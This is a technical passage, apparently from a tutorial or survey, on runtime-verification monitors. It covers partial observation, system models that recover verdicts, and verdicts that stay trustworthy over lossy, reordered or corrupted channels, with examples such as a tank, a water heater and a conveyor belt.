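On any given trace, a monitor with a finer sensor map reaches every verdict that a monitor with a coarser map reaches, at the same step or earlier. One map is finer than another if its readings determine the other map's readings. Every trace compatible with the finer readings is then also compatible with the coarser ones. So if the property holds on all traces compatible with the coarser readings, it also holds on all traces compatible with the finer ones, and the same is true of violations. Ciccone and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any refinement of an observation.

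Even so, a finer map can turn a monitorable property into a non-monitorable one. In one example system, every trace starts with a letter, a or b. After a, the proposition p may or may not hold at each step, forever. After b, the same is true until a marker r appears, as it eventually must, and from then on p never holds. The property is "p holds infinitely often". The coarse map shows everything except the first letter, which the finer map also shows.

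With the coarse map, the property is monitorable. As long as r has not appeared, the trace may have started with b, so r could come next and make the verdict "false". With the finer map, the monitor reads the first letter. If it is b, the verdict is immediately "false", because r is certain to come. If it is a, no later reading can settle the property, so a is an ugly prefix and the property is not monitorable.

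| Trace | Verdict with the coarse map | Verdict with the finer map |
|---|---|---|
| starts with a | unknown forever | unknown forever |
| starts with b | false when r appears | false at the first step |

The finer map does better on one kind of trace and at least as well on the other, but it fails the definition while the coarse map passes. The definition requires only that some trace compatible with the readings lead to a verdict, even if it is not the actual trace. On a trace that starts with a, the coarse map passes only because the monitor cannot rule out b. With the finer map, the monitor can rule out b and determine that no verdict will ever come, so the map fails.

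Switching to a finer map preserves diagnosability, because diagnosability requires the monitor to learn of the fault on every faulty trace. Switching to a coarser map preserves opacity for the same reason. A finer map does not always preserve monitorability, because monitorability requires only that some continuation gives a verdict.

Diekert and colleagues call the classical definition "not robust" because of a similar weakness. Any property of sequences of a's and b's becomes monitorable if we add a third letter c to the alphabet and count every sequence containing a c as a violation. The monitor can then wait for a c, even though none ever occurs. Similarly, a monitor for 7-bit ASCII text could wait for one of the 33 non-printable characters and ignore everything else. A system model that excludes the unused letter prevents this, because Bollig's definition considers only feasible continuations.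 A system model does not help with the finer map, since traces starting with a and traces starting with b can both occur.

Diekert and colleagues ask whether a more robust definition of monitorability exists that is still useful. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Ferguson and colleagues propose a logic for comparing the definitions, and Amjad and colleagues arrange several of them in a computer-checked hierarchy. Whether a property is monitorable also depends on which verdicts the monitor can give. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* replaces true and false with a semantics that grades how badly a trace violates a formula, and all 97 formulas in the collection that Bauer and colleagues had tested become monitorable.

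When comparing two sensors, it is more useful to know which verdicts the monitor can still reach from each position in the graph from step 5 than to know only whether the property is monitorable. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) uses the same reachability check to build monitors for non-monitorable properties. Such a monitor stops as soon as no verdict is reachable, which frees memory and computing time on a small robot. Ciccone and colleagues get the same effect by running two monitors, one for the tightest safety property that contains the original property and one for the largest co-safety property inside it. The first gives exactly the original's "false" verdicts and the second exactly its "true" verdicts, so the pair can report which of the two are still possible. In the example with *a* and *b*, a monitor of this kind with the finer map would finish at the first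 step on every trace, either with "false" or without a verdict. With the coarse map, it would have to keep running until *r* appeared, and it would never stop on a trace that started with *a*.

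## Using a model of the system to recover verdicts

The monitor for the tank with the clipped sensor was useless until it was given one rule about how fast water can fall, and that rule did not describe the pump, the pipes or the controller. Engineers usually know a few such facts about the system they monitor, from its design documents, its source code or physics. A monitor that uses them can reach verdicts that the readings alone would not support.

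### Black, gray and white boxes

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) classifies monitors by how much knowledge of the system they use. A black-box monitor treats every behaviour as possible, as in the classical theory. A white-box monitor reasons with complete precision about the traces the system can produce. A gray-box monitor combines the readings with a partial or approximate model.

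An approximate model is safe if it includes every trace the system can produce, even if it also includes some that the system can't. As with a sensor error bound that is too wide, the extra traces can only prevent the monitor from reaching some verdicts, whereas a missing trace can make a verdict wrong.

In the earlier examples of hidden errors, the model excluded some possible pasts. A model can also exclude possible futures, which lets the monitor reach a verdict before the deciding event happens.

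### Monitorability under an assumption

*Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) develops the theory for monitors with full observation. An assumption is a set of traces, which is the same thing as a system model. It can come from knowledge about the system, its environment or the results of another monitor. A property is monitorable under an assumption A if, after any prefix that A allows, a verdict is still possible within A. This is the same as Bollig's monitorability of a model and a property when every reading shows the full state.

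Their opening example is the property "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement". A classical monitor can never decide it, because after any prefix, pending requests may still be acknowledged and a later request may still go unanswered. Now suppose the server has a known defect and never acknowledges anything again if a second request arrives before it has acknowledged the first. Two requests in a row can still follow any prefix, and the monitor could then give the verdict "false", so the property is monitorable under this assumption.

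The assumption is modest, since it does not guarantee that the server ever answers a request. If two requests never arrive in a row, the monitor's verdict stays at "unknown". We could also assume that the server acknowledges every request. The verdict would then be "true" before the first reading, but only because the engineer had assumed it.

Henzinger and Saraç prove that if P and Q are monitorable under a fixed assumption A, then so are "not P", "P and Q" and "P or Q". For the conjunction, any prefix can be extended until P is settled, and then further until Q is settled. Both verdicts are final, so together they settle "P and Q".

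The effect of changing the assumption is less predictable, and a stronger assumption can make a monitorable property non-monitorable. For example, the property "the machine never crashes, and from some point on it stays idle for good" is monitorable with no assumption, because a crash could follow any prefix and would make the verdict "false". If we assume that the machine never crashes, the monitor only has to decide whether the machine eventually stays idle for good. That property has the form F G p, which is not monitorable.

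Cimatti and colleagues prove that, on any given readings, a stronger assumption never turns a "true" or "false" back into "unknown", so this is not a reason to withhold knowledge from the monitor. Without the assumption, the possible verdict depended on a crash that the machine could not produce. As with the finer sensor map in the previous section, the extra information rules out only verdicts that could never have been reached.

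Some properties stay monitorable however much the assumption is strengthened. Safety and co-safety can be defined relative to an assumption A by considering only the traces and continuations in A. Henzinger and Saraç show that safety and co-safety properties in this relative sense, and all their Boolean combinations, are monitorable under A and under every stronger assumption.

An assumption can also reduce the number of counters a monitor needs. Suppose the property is that at every moment a shop has delivered no more parcels than it has shipped, and has shipped no more than customers have ordered. A monitor needs two counters, one for each comparison. If the warehouse already has a monitor that guarantees that shipments never exceed orders, one counter is enough. More generally, Henzinger and Saraç prove that for every k there is a property that needs k counters, but only k − ℓ under an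 assumption that itself takes ℓ counters to check.

### Verdicts before the event

According to Cimatti and colleagues, Martin Leucker was the first to use assumptions to make LTL monitors predictive. In 2012, Zhang, Leucker and Dong showed how to derive such assumptions from the monitored program by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The analysis may find that certain events must follow a given point in the run. The monitor then evaluates the property on the prefix followed by those events, rather than on the prefix alone.

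For example, suppose a program must never write to a file after closing it, and the program enters a branch in which the next two file operations are a close and a write. An ordinary monitor returns "false" at the write, but a predictive monitor returns "false" when the program enters the branch, which leaves time to stop the program.

A forced sequence of events helps only where the code leaves no choice. Assumption-based runtime verification accepts any system model, including one that relates hidden variables to visible ones. After each reading, the monitor considers the traces in the model that fit all the readings so far, and asks whether any of them satisfies the property and whether any violates it:

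| Does a fitting trace satisfy the property? | Does a fitting trace violate it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | unknown |
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| no | no | out-of-model |

In the last row, no trace in the model is consistent with the readings, so the model or the readings must be wrong. Without this fourth verdict, the monitor could equally report "true" or "false", because any property holds for every trace in an empty set.

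*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to models with numerical variables and illustrates it with a water heater. The water starts at 0 degrees. Its temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, until it reaches 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is off, until it reaches 0. Once on, the heater stays on unless a fault occurs, and a fault switches it off permanently. The monitor observes the temperature and the switch-on command, but not the fault or whether the heater is on.

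The property is "after every switch-on command, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees", which has the same form as the request example and is not monitorable without a model. Suppose the command comes at the first step and the temperature readings are 0, 20 and 10. The rise to 20 shows that the heater was on, and the fall to 10 shows that it went off. Only a fault could have turned it off, and the fault is permanent, so the water will never reach 100 and the verdict at the third reading is "false".

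A deadline makes the property easier to refute. For example, the water may have to reach 100 degrees within seven steps but still be below 40 after four. Even the fastest heating adds only 60 degrees in the remaining three steps, so the monitor returns "false" three steps before the deadline.

### Computing the verdict

The monitor can work without storing the readings. It translates the property and its negation into two automata, combines each with the model, and keeps a belief set for each combination, as in the decision procedure for monitorability. The first set contains the states the system could be in now if the trace satisfies the property, and the second contains those it could be in if the trace violates the property. After each reading, the monitor updates both sets, checks whether an infinite trace of the model can still continue from each, and uses the two results to find the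 matching row of the table.

If the system has finitely many states, a compact data structure can hold the sets. With a real-valued temperature, a set can be infinite, so Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta represent it by a formula. At each step, the program writes down how the old and new values are related, then eliminates the old values from the formula. Otherwise the formula would encode the whole history and grow with every reading. Even with this elimination, there can be no limit on the size of the formulas the sets need.

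The check for an infinite continuation calls a model checker, which is slow. The optimised version first runs faster tests that often give the answer, such as a search for a short repeating continuation. It calls the full model checker at most twice in a run.

The finite-state version also accepts a reset signal, which is useful because a verdict of "true" or "false" is otherwise final. Suppose that, in the model, a fuse can blow only once, and the property is "the fuse never blows". When the fuse blows, the verdict becomes "false" and stays "false" until a reset. After a repair, an operator can reset the monitor to evaluate the property from the present moment. The reset preserves the monitor's information about the past, including that the only possible failure has already happened, so the new verdict is immediately "true". If the fuse blew again, the verdict would be out-of-model.

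### Tests on real-time systems

The real-time version by Cimatti and colleagues uses models with clocks. They tested it on three small systems. The earlier example of the hidden event b comes from their work.

The first produces ten events, each 50 to 100 time units after the one before. The property requires the tenth event to occur within 675 units of the first. After the seventh event, for instance, the last three gaps will take between 150 and 300 units in total. The system is therefore certain to meet the deadline if the seventh event comes no more than 375 units after the first, and certain to miss it if the seventh comes more than 525 units after. The table shows when the monitor reached its verdicts in 1,000 random runs.

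| Event received | New verdicts without the model | New "true" verdicts with the model | New "false" verdicts with the model | Still unknown with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 999 |
| 7th | 0 | 17 | 15 | 967 |
| 8th | 0 | 81 | 90 | 796 |
| 9th | 33 (all false) | 165 | 153 | 478 |
| 10th | 457 (all false) | 246 | 232 | 0 |

The monitor decided 522 runs before the tenth event with the model and 33 without it. The model also allowed the monitor to return the verdict "true". Without it, 510 runs were still undecided at the end, because the sequence might begin again and miss its deadline the next time.

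Hidden events slow the monitor down because more histories fit the readings. In a sequence of 100 events with two stretches of 20 hidden ones, the time to compute a verdict grew steadily during each stretch and dropped at the next visible event. The computation time averaged 25 microseconds and never exceeded 116. With 5,000 hidden events in a row, the maximum was 32 milliseconds.

The second system is a conveyor belt on which a task takes 8 to 10 time units normally and 7 to 9 after a permanent, invisible fault. The property is that no fault ever occurs. If the monitor knows the times exactly, a task that takes less than 8 units proves a fault. If the times are uncertain, the monitor may need several readings to prove one. Suppose a task starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10, and the next task starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18. Each task, taken alone, could have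 lasted 8 units. But without a fault, the first task would have stopped no earlier than 9, and the second would have started no earlier than 11 and stopped no earlier than 19. Since the second task stopped by 18, there must have been a fault.

Cimatti and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of a faulty belt and gave the monitor the time of each reading only as an interval 2 units wide. The monitor detected the fault after two readings in 93 runs. Most detections came fairly early, but the slowest took 77 readings.

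In the third system, several jobs compete for two machines, and the model has to include every combination of their states. Going from two jobs to nine enlarged the model from 14 states to 14,336 and raised the longest wait for a verdict from 0.1 milliseconds to about 1.3 seconds.

In all three tests, the readings came from behaviour that the model allowed. The figures therefore measure how much a correct model helps, but not how often an engineer's model of a real conveyor belt would be correct.

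### Properties of several traces at once

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern a set of traces together, and no single trace can satisfy or violate them. Many security and privacy requirements are hyperproperties. Stucki and colleagues begin with a confidentiality rule that any two runs of a system must show a certain event at the same steps, since an outsider could otherwise learn something from the difference. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as it has two runs that differ in this way.

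If the rule is instead "for every run, there is a different run that shows the event at the same steps", the monitor can never return "true" or "false". A run without a match may get one later, so the monitor can't return "false". Even if every run has a match, a new run may not, so it can't return "true".

Stucki and colleagues make this precise for rules of the form "for every run there is a run such that, at every step, the two states are related by R". A black-box monitor can never decide such a rule if every state is related to some state and at least one state v is not related to itself. Whatever finite collection of unfinished runs the monitor has received, the rule could still hold or fail. It holds if we extend the collection to the set of all possible runs, because every run then has a partner. It fails if we instead extend all the runs to the same length and add v as the next state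 of each, because no run then has a partner at that step.

If either condition fails, the rule is trivially monitorable. When every state is related to itself, each run can be paired with itself, so the rule always holds. When some state is related to nothing, a single run that reaches it breaks the rule.

A model helps by limiting which partners could still appear. Stucki and colleagues apply this to data minimisation, the principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. They call a program with inputs from separate sources minimal if, for any two different values of one input, there are values of the other inputs for which the outputs differ. An auction program that returns the highest bid is minimal, because bids of 5 and 7 give different results when all other bids are lower. A program that takes x and y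 and returns x is not minimal, because changing y never changes the output.

With infinitely many possible inputs, a black-box monitor can never decide whether a program is minimal. It has no information about what the program computes, so it cannot rule out a future pair of runs with different outputs. The gray-box monitor has access to the code. It collects the input values that occur in real runs and, for each pair of values of the same input, calls a static verifier to check whether any values of the other inputs would make the outputs differ. The verifier works through the program with symbols in place of numbers and passes the resulting formula to an automatic solver. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the verdict is "false".

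Suppose a program that returns its first input, x, has run on (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs, 1 and 3, differ, so the two runs alone don't reveal a problem. The verifier, however, can prove that changing the second input from 2 to 4 never changes the output, whatever the first input is. With that proof, the two runs are enough to show that the program collects data it does not need.

For sufficiently rich programming languages, no algorithm can check every program in advance. The check is narrower at run time because the two values are given, but the solver may still fail to complete it, and the verdict then stays "unknown". The monitor never returns "true", because with infinitely many inputs a new pair of values can always arrive.

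A perfect model does not guarantee a usable monitor. A deterministic program with a fixed input has exactly one trace, so a white-box description determines whether it will halt. "The program halts" is therefore monitorable for this system under the classical definition. But no monitor can compute the answer for every such program, because that would solve the halting problem. Stucki and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable only if a program can compute the verdicts.

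### Predictors learned from data

If engineers cannot write down a model, they can train a predictor on recorded runs. For the tank, it might take the last twenty readings and forecast the highest level in the next ten steps. The forecast cannot rule anything out with certainty, but conformal prediction can bound how often it is too low. Engineers set aside 99 recorded runs that were not used in training, make one forecast in each, and record the error, which is the true level minus the forecast. Let q be the 95th smallest of these 99 errors. In a new run, the true level exceeds the forecast plus q with a probability of at most 5 per cent. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the forecast plus q reaches 5, the probability that an overflow follows without an alarm is also at most 5 per cent.

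The bound requires the new run to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that all 100 come about in the same way and any order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100. This argument still holds under partial observation. A poor sensor only increases q, although someone needs a better gauge during calibration to record the true levels. Exchangeability fails if the sensor drifts after calibration, if the tank gets a new pump, or if operators change how the runs unfold by responding to the alarms. The bound is also weak when overflows are rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it if only 2 per cent of runs overflow.

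### What the verdict now depends on

A classical verdict of "false" means that the trace violates the property. When the monitor uses a model, the verdict means that the trace violates the property if the trace is in the model, so Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta call their verdicts "conditionally true" and "conditionally false".

The water heater's monitor can return a wrong verdict if the model is incomplete. Suppose there is no fault, but somebody draws hot water and cold water flows in. The readings are again 0, 20 and 10, and the monitor again returns "false", although the heater is still on and the water will reach 100 degrees. The model has no rule for cold water flowing in, so it does not contain the real trace. At the next step, the temperature rises to 25. In the model, the temperature cannot rise after a fault, so the verdict changes to out-of-model.

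A verdict of "true" or "false" is therefore no longer final. Cimatti and colleagues prove that it can change only to out-of-model, which never changes. The out-of-model verdict gives some protection against a wrong model, but it may come too late. In the example, an operator may already have shut the heater down after the third reading. The temperature would then have kept falling, as the model predicts after a fault, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

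### Choosing the weakest model that suffices

Every rule in a model excludes traces, and might exclude the one the system actually produces. It therefore makes sense to start with the verdict the operator needs and add only the rules that make it reachable. When the decision procedure from the previous section fails, it returns an ugly prefix. The engineer can look for a rule that removes this obstacle, add it and run the procedure again. Once the verdict is reachable, it is worth deleting the rules one at a time to find out which are necessary.

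This makes the heater's model much smaller. To return "false" on the seven-step deadline, the monitor needs only the rule that the temperature never rises by more than 20 degrees per step. It does not need the rules about faults, cooling or the switch, so cold water flowing in does not affect this verdict. The heater's power rating can support the 20-degree limit. If nobody is sure of that limit, 25 degrees is safer, but the monitor can then return "false" after four steps only if the water is below 25 degrees instead of 40. For the property without a deadline, the exact rates do not matter, but the monitor needs the rules that the temperature rises only while the heater is on and falls only while it is off, that only a fault switches the heater off, and that the fault is permanent. Of these, cold water breaks only the rule about falling temperature.

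Henzinger and Saraç give a general construction that makes any property monitorable by assuming that the traces that prevent monitoring never occur. Take the property "b holds at the first step, and a holds either at the first step or infinitely often". If b holds at the first step but a does not, the monitor has to decide whether a holds infinitely often, so the construction excludes exactly the traces that start this way. The engineer has to determine from knowledge of the system whether the real system ever starts this way. For the property "a holds infinitely often" on its own, the construction excludes every trace, so the resulting assumption is useless.

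There may also be no single weakest model. Two assumptions can each make a property monitorable while the weaker assumption "one or the other holds" does not. Suppose that a signal c guarantees that the property is true under the first assumption and false under the second. If the engineer does not know which assumption holds, the monitor cannot use c to reach a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç prove that merging two assumptions keeps the property monitorable if they can never lead to opposite verdicts on the same trace. They leave open when a property has a unique weakest assumption.

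## Allowing for readings that are lost, repeated, reordered or corrupted

With the clipped sensor and a valve that drops the water to 2, the tank's monitor detects an overflow when a reading of 4 is followed directly by a 2. Suppose the water falls normally from 4 through 3 to 2, and the network loses the middle reading. The monitor receives 4, 2 and returns "false", although the tank has not overflowed. The property, the observation map and the model are all correct, but the channel is faulty. The channel consists of the sensor, the processing and the transmission between the true state and the monitor's input. It is faithful if it delivers exactly the readings that the observation map specifies.

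When overflows are rare, even a low rate of loss can cause more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that each month the water falls from 4 through 3 to 2 a thousand times, the tank overflows five times, and the channel loses 1 per cent of the readings. The monitor then raises about ten false alarms and about five correct ones.

### Four kinds of damage

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (2021), work out which verdicts still hold when a channel damages the readings it carries. They describe damage as a relation between the finite sequence the system sends and the one that arrives, and define four basic kinds.

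| Kind of damage | What one instance does | How 4, 3, 2 might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | removes one reading | 4, 2 |
| Repetition | delivers one reading twice in a row | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Reordering | swaps two neighbouring readings | 4, 2, 3 |
| Corruption | replaces one reading with another | 4, 3, 0 |

A channel can lose, repeat, reorder or corrupt readings several times, or do these in combination. The engineer knows which of these faults can occur, but nothing in the readings marks where they occurred. For example, packets sent over UDP, the internet's simplest transport protocol, may arrive corrupted or out of order, and the debugging hardware on some ARM processors loses events when too many come at once.

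It often helps to define the possible damage more narrowly. If a protocol guarantees delivery of high-priority messages and drops only low-priority ones, a monitor may still be able to decide a property about the high-priority messages, even if it could not do so when any message might be lost. Loss, repetition and corruption together can turn any non-empty sequence into any other, so an engineer who cannot rule out at least one of them cannot rely on any verdict.

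### Immunity and trustworthy verdicts

A property is immune to a kind of damage if the damaged readings always give the same verdict as the undamaged ones. Even when a property is not immune, a particular verdict can still be reliable. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if the monitor reaches it on damaged readings only when it would also have reached it on the undamaged ones.

When a channel loses readings, the verdict "true" for F p ("p eventually happens") is still trustworthy, because the system must have sent any p that arrives. But the channel may lose the only p, and the monitor then stays at "unknown" when it should have returned "true". F p is therefore not immune, because immunity requires all three verdicts to be trustworthy.

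Kauffman and colleagues call a property monitorable over an unreliable channel only if it is monitorable over a perfect one and also immune. F p fails this test when readings can be lost. That seems too strict for a developer who only wants to know when p has happened, since lost readings never make the monitor report p falsely. But the developer can't conclude from the monitor's silence that p hasn't happened. Similarly, a monitor for "p never happens" raises only correct alarms, but it may stay silent because the channel dropped the violation.

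Under these definitions, if several instances of damage can change a verdict, a single instance can too. Suppose ten losses turn a sequence with the verdict "true" into one with the verdict "unknown". If we apply the losses one at a time, the verdict must change at one of the ten steps. The sequence just before that step is one the system could have sent, so a single loss can change the verdict. A more reliable network makes wrong verdicts rarer, but an untrustworthy verdict remains untrustworthy unless the network eliminates that kind of damage altogether.

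The argument works only if the system could send every intermediate sequence. This is true in the classical setting, but a system model can exclude some of them, and then the number of losses does matter.

The definitions also do not account for delay. If the channel swaps a p with the reading after it, the monitor for F p returns "true" one reading late, which still counts as the same verdict. Some low-priority messages from the Curiosity rover arrive days after it sends them. Until then, the monitor is in the same position as if the channel had lost them.

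### Which verdicts survive

The table applies these definitions to five formulas. The second column lists the firm verdicts possible on a perfect channel, and the remaining columns list those that stay trustworthy under each kind of damage.

| Formula | Perfect channel | Loss | Repetition | Reordering | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p (p always holds) | false | false | false | false | none |
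| F p (p holds at some point) | true | true | true | true | none |
| F (p ∧ X F p) (p holds at least twice) | true | true | none | true | none |
| p U q (p holds until q does) | true, false | none | true, false | none | none |
| X p (p holds at the second step) | true, false | none | none | none | none |

Undoing a loss means inserting a reading, so "false" is trustworthy under loss exactly when inserting a reading anywhere in a bad prefix leaves it bad, and "true" is trustworthy when the same holds for good prefixes. For G p, "false" is trustworthy because a bad prefix contains a reading without p, and no insertion removes it. For p U q, "true" is not trustworthy. The prefix consisting of q alone is good, but if the channel lost an earlier reading with neither p nor q, the property had already failed.

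Kauffman and colleagues state this condition for whole infinite traces. In their version, "false" is trustworthy only if inserting readings into a violating trace never makes the trace acceptable. This is stricter than necessary, as the property "p happens at some point and q always holds" shows. A trace on which q always holds but p never does violates the property, and inserting a reading where both hold makes the trace acceptable, so the property fails their condition. But the monitor returns "false" only after a reading without q, and losing readings cannot create one, so the verdict is still trustworthy.

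No property whose verdict starts at "unknown" and can become firm is fully immune to loss, because if the channel loses every reading, the monitor never leaves its initial state.

Corruption is the worst of the four because no informative verdict is trustworthy if any reading can change into any other. If a sequence of readings gives the verdict "false", some other sequence of the same length does not, since otherwise the property would be false from the start. We can turn the second sequence into the first by replacing one reading at a time, and at some step the verdict changes to "false". Corrupting the reading replaced at that step would therefore cause a false alarm. The same argument applies to the verdict "true".

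A property is immune to repetition if it does not depend on how many steps lie between events or on how often a reading occurs. Every formula without the operator X is immune. Leslie Lamport argued in 1983 for leaving X out of temporal logic. Some formulas with X are immune too. The tank's alarm is one example, because repeating readings cannot separate a 4 from the 2 directly after it or bring together a 4 and a 2 that were apart.

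When readings may be reordered, a monitor can reach only verdicts that don't depend on order. According to Kauffman and colleagues, these are verdicts on properties about the presence or absence of certain symbols, such as F p and G p. Properties that count occurrences also qualify, because reordering doesn't change the counts.

These simple properties are common in practice. Kauffman and colleagues sorted the patterns from Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's survey of specifications. Of the properties that apply to a whole run, 37.2 per cent require something to happen always, never, at some point or a limited number of times. Most of the others concern order. Some require one event to come before another, which a monitor can still check if readings are repeated, but not if they are reordered. Others require every request to get a response eventually, which a monitor cannot decide even on a perfect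 channel.

### Testing for immunity

For a property with a finite-state monitor, a program can check immunity to any of the four kinds, or to a kind the engineer has defined. The method compares what the monitor does with and without one instance of damage:

1. Start from each state the monitor can reach. Feed in a short sequence and, separately, its damaged version. One reading is enough for loss, repetition and corruption, while reordering needs two.
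2. Put the two resulting states in one group, because their verdicts must agree from now on.
3. Feed the same next reading to both states and group the two states that result. Merge groups that overlap, and continue until nothing changes.
4. The property is immune if no group contains states with different verdicts.

The monitor for F p has two states, "unknown" and "true". From "unknown", it moves to "true" if a p arrives and stays at "unknown" if the p is lost. The test for loss therefore puts both states in one group, and because their verdicts differ, the property is not immune to loss. The test for reordering compares both orders of each pair of readings. A p and a reading without p lead to "true" in either order, and the other pairs also give the same result in both orders, so the property is immune to reordering.

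The test is fast. Its running time grows almost linearly with the number of states when the damage affects only one or two readings. Building the monitor can take far longer, but a developer has to build one anyway.

The program checks only for immunity, so it rejects F p under loss without reporting that "true" is trustworthy. Kauffman and colleagues leave to future work a test for single verdicts under custom damage. For a finite-state monitor, it would be enough to keep each pair of states in order, with the undamaged state first, instead of merging the two. A verdict is then trustworthy if no pair has it only in the second position.

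### Why verdicts gained from a model can be fragile

When readings can be lost, a monitor with a perfect gauge is still right if it returns "false" for "the level is never 5", because any 5 it receives was really there. A monitor with the clipped sensor and no model never returns "false", so it cannot raise a false alarm. Loss can cause a false alarm only in the monitor that combines the clipped sensor with a model. That monitor infers the overflow from two consecutive readings that should not be consecutive, and losing the readings between them can produce the same pair.

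A repeated reading can cause a wrong verdict when a rule has a deadline. In the earlier water heater example with a deadline of seven steps, the monitor returns "false" if the water is below 40 degrees after four steps. Suppose the water is at 30 degrees after three steps and the channel repeats that reading. The monitor counts the repeat as a fourth step and returns "false", although four steps remain and the water could still reach 100 degrees. A time stamp on each reading would prevent this mistake.

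An engineer can include the damage in the model. If the tank's channel never loses two readings in a row, the monitor has to allow for one missing level between any two readings it receives. When it receives 4 and then 2, it returns "unknown" instead of a false alarm, since the levels may have been 4, 3, 2.

So do nearly all the correct alarms. After a reading of 4, the only next reading that still proves an overflow is 1. Two normal steps from level 4 cannot bring the water below 2, but the levels 5, 2, 1 would produce these readings if the 2 were lost. The monitor can therefore detect an overflow only if the channel loses the reading right after it and the water then falls one more level. The property still counts as monitorable, but nobody should rely on this alarm.

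Lowering the valve's setting from 2 to 1 works much better. An overflow now produces 4 followed by 1, while a normal fall from 4 to 1 passes through both 3 and 2, so the channel would have to lose two readings in a row to produce a false alarm. Losing only one reading is less harmful because, in the model, the water can never go straight from 3 to 1.

### Damage and knowledge in one language

Ferguson and colleagues developed a logic, EDMon, whose formulas can describe both damage and what a finite sequence settles. Each formula is evaluated at a point, which consists of the readings sent so far and the infinite rest of the trace. EDMon adds three main operators to LTL:

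- D A, "determined A", holds if A holds however the trace continues. The verdict "true" on a property φ is D φ, and "false" is D ¬φ.
- ⟨μ⟩ A holds if damage of kind μ could turn the readings sent so far into a sequence for which A holds.
- ⟨obs⟩ A holds if A holds after the next reading.

The verdict "true" is trustworthy under damage μ if the formula ⟨μ⟩ D φ → D φ holds at every point. This means that if some damaged version of the readings is enough to establish that φ holds, the undamaged readings are too. EDMon has no system model, so it treats every sequence of states as possible.

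The new results first address which formula a monitor should check on the readings it receives to determine whether A was true of the readings the system sent. Ferguson and colleagues call a formula B a surrogate for A if receiving readings that satisfy B guarantees that A was true of the readings sent. A formula that is never true is a surrogate for every formula, but it never triggers an alarm. The best surrogate is the weakest one, because it triggers an alarm in as many cases as possible without ever being wrong.

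For counting properties, Ferguson and colleagues find the exact condition that the monitor should check on the readings it receives. Suppose the channel has corrupted at most l readings. To be certain that the system sent p at least k times, the monitor should wait until it has received p at least k + l times. This is safe because corruption can add at most l false occurrences, and they prove that no weaker LTL formula is safe. Similarly, to be certain that the system sent p fewer than k + l times, the monitor must be able to conclude that p arrives fewer than k times.

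If the level gauge is perfect and the channel corrupts at most two readings, a monitor that raises an alarm at the third 5 never raises a false one. This is compatible with the earlier finding that even one corruption makes every firm verdict untrustworthy. That finding applies when the monitor checks the original property on the damaged readings, but this monitor checks a stricter property. The stricter check misses a tank that overflows only once or twice. The limit of two corruptions also covers the whole run, so a channel with a steady error rate will eventually exceed it.

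EDMon can also combine two damaged channels that report on the same instrument. Suppose channel A may swap one pair of neighbouring readings, channel B may corrupt one reading, and both deliver 2, 3, 4. With only channel A, the true order could have been 3, 2, 4, and with only channel B, any one of the three readings could be wrong. With both, the first two readings must have been 2 and 3, because a swap among the three would put two of them in the wrong place, and channel B can corrupt only one.

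The last reading remains uncertain. If the system sent 2, 3, 3, 4, channel A could have swapped the last two readings and channel B could have corrupted the third, so that both begin with 2, 3, 4. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that if both channels deliver the same n + 1 mutually exclusive readings, the first n are correct.

### When the channel marks its gaps

Lost messages are difficult to handle mostly because the receiver doesn't know where the loss happened. Sequence numbers solve this by letting the receiver restore the order, discard repeats and count the missing messages at each point. Curiosity's messages carry such numbers. A checksum, a short code computed from a message's content, helps with corruption in transmission, because the receiver can discard a message that fails the check and treat it as a marked gap.

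In *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) build monitors for readings with gaps, whether accidental or deliberate. In their example, a program steps through a collection with an iterator. It creates the iterator (c), requests the next item (n), and may update the collection (u). Requesting the next item after an update is an error.

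Suppose the program produces c, n, n, u, n, and the monitor receives c, a gap of two events, u, n. Each missing event could be an n or a u, which gives four possibilities. All four end in u, n, so the monitor can report the error with certainty. If it instead receives c, a gap of two events, u, u, the verdict is "unknown", because the missing events could be n, n, which is harmless, or u, n, which is an error.

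A gap of k events has 2ᵏ possible fillings here, so listing them soon becomes impractical. The monitor keeps a belief set instead. At a gap of k events, it replaces the set with all the states reachable from it in k events. It raises an alarm only when the error state is the only one left. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that this monitor never raises a false alarm and that no other monitor without false alarms detects more violations. Their construction can instead raise an alarm as soon as an error is possible, which avoids missed violations but allows false alarms.

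More detailed gap marks let the monitor reach more verdicts. If the mark in the last example also records that both missing events were n's, the monitor can rule out an error so far. Kushwaha and colleagues also cover events that vanish without any mark, by having the belief set allow for any number of them between two readings. If any number of the tank's readings could vanish this way, every fall after a 4 could be normal, and the monitor could never prove an overflow.

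The next table compares the tank's ordinary monitor, which ignores gaps, with one that accounts for how many readings are missing. The valve again drops the water to 2.

| True levels | Readings received | Ordinary monitor | Monitor with counted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | false | false |
| 4, 3, 2 | 4, one missing, 2 | false (a false alarm) | unknown |
| 4, 5, 2 | 4, one missing, 2 | false | unknown |
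| 5, 2, 1 | 4, one missing, 1 | out-of-model | false |

When nothing is missing, the second monitor still raises every alarm. In the last row it does better than the ordinary monitor, which reports that its model is wrong because the model does not allow a fall from 4 to 1. But the middle rows have the same readings and only one has an overflow, so no monitor can tell them apart with certainty.

### Filling gaps with probabilities

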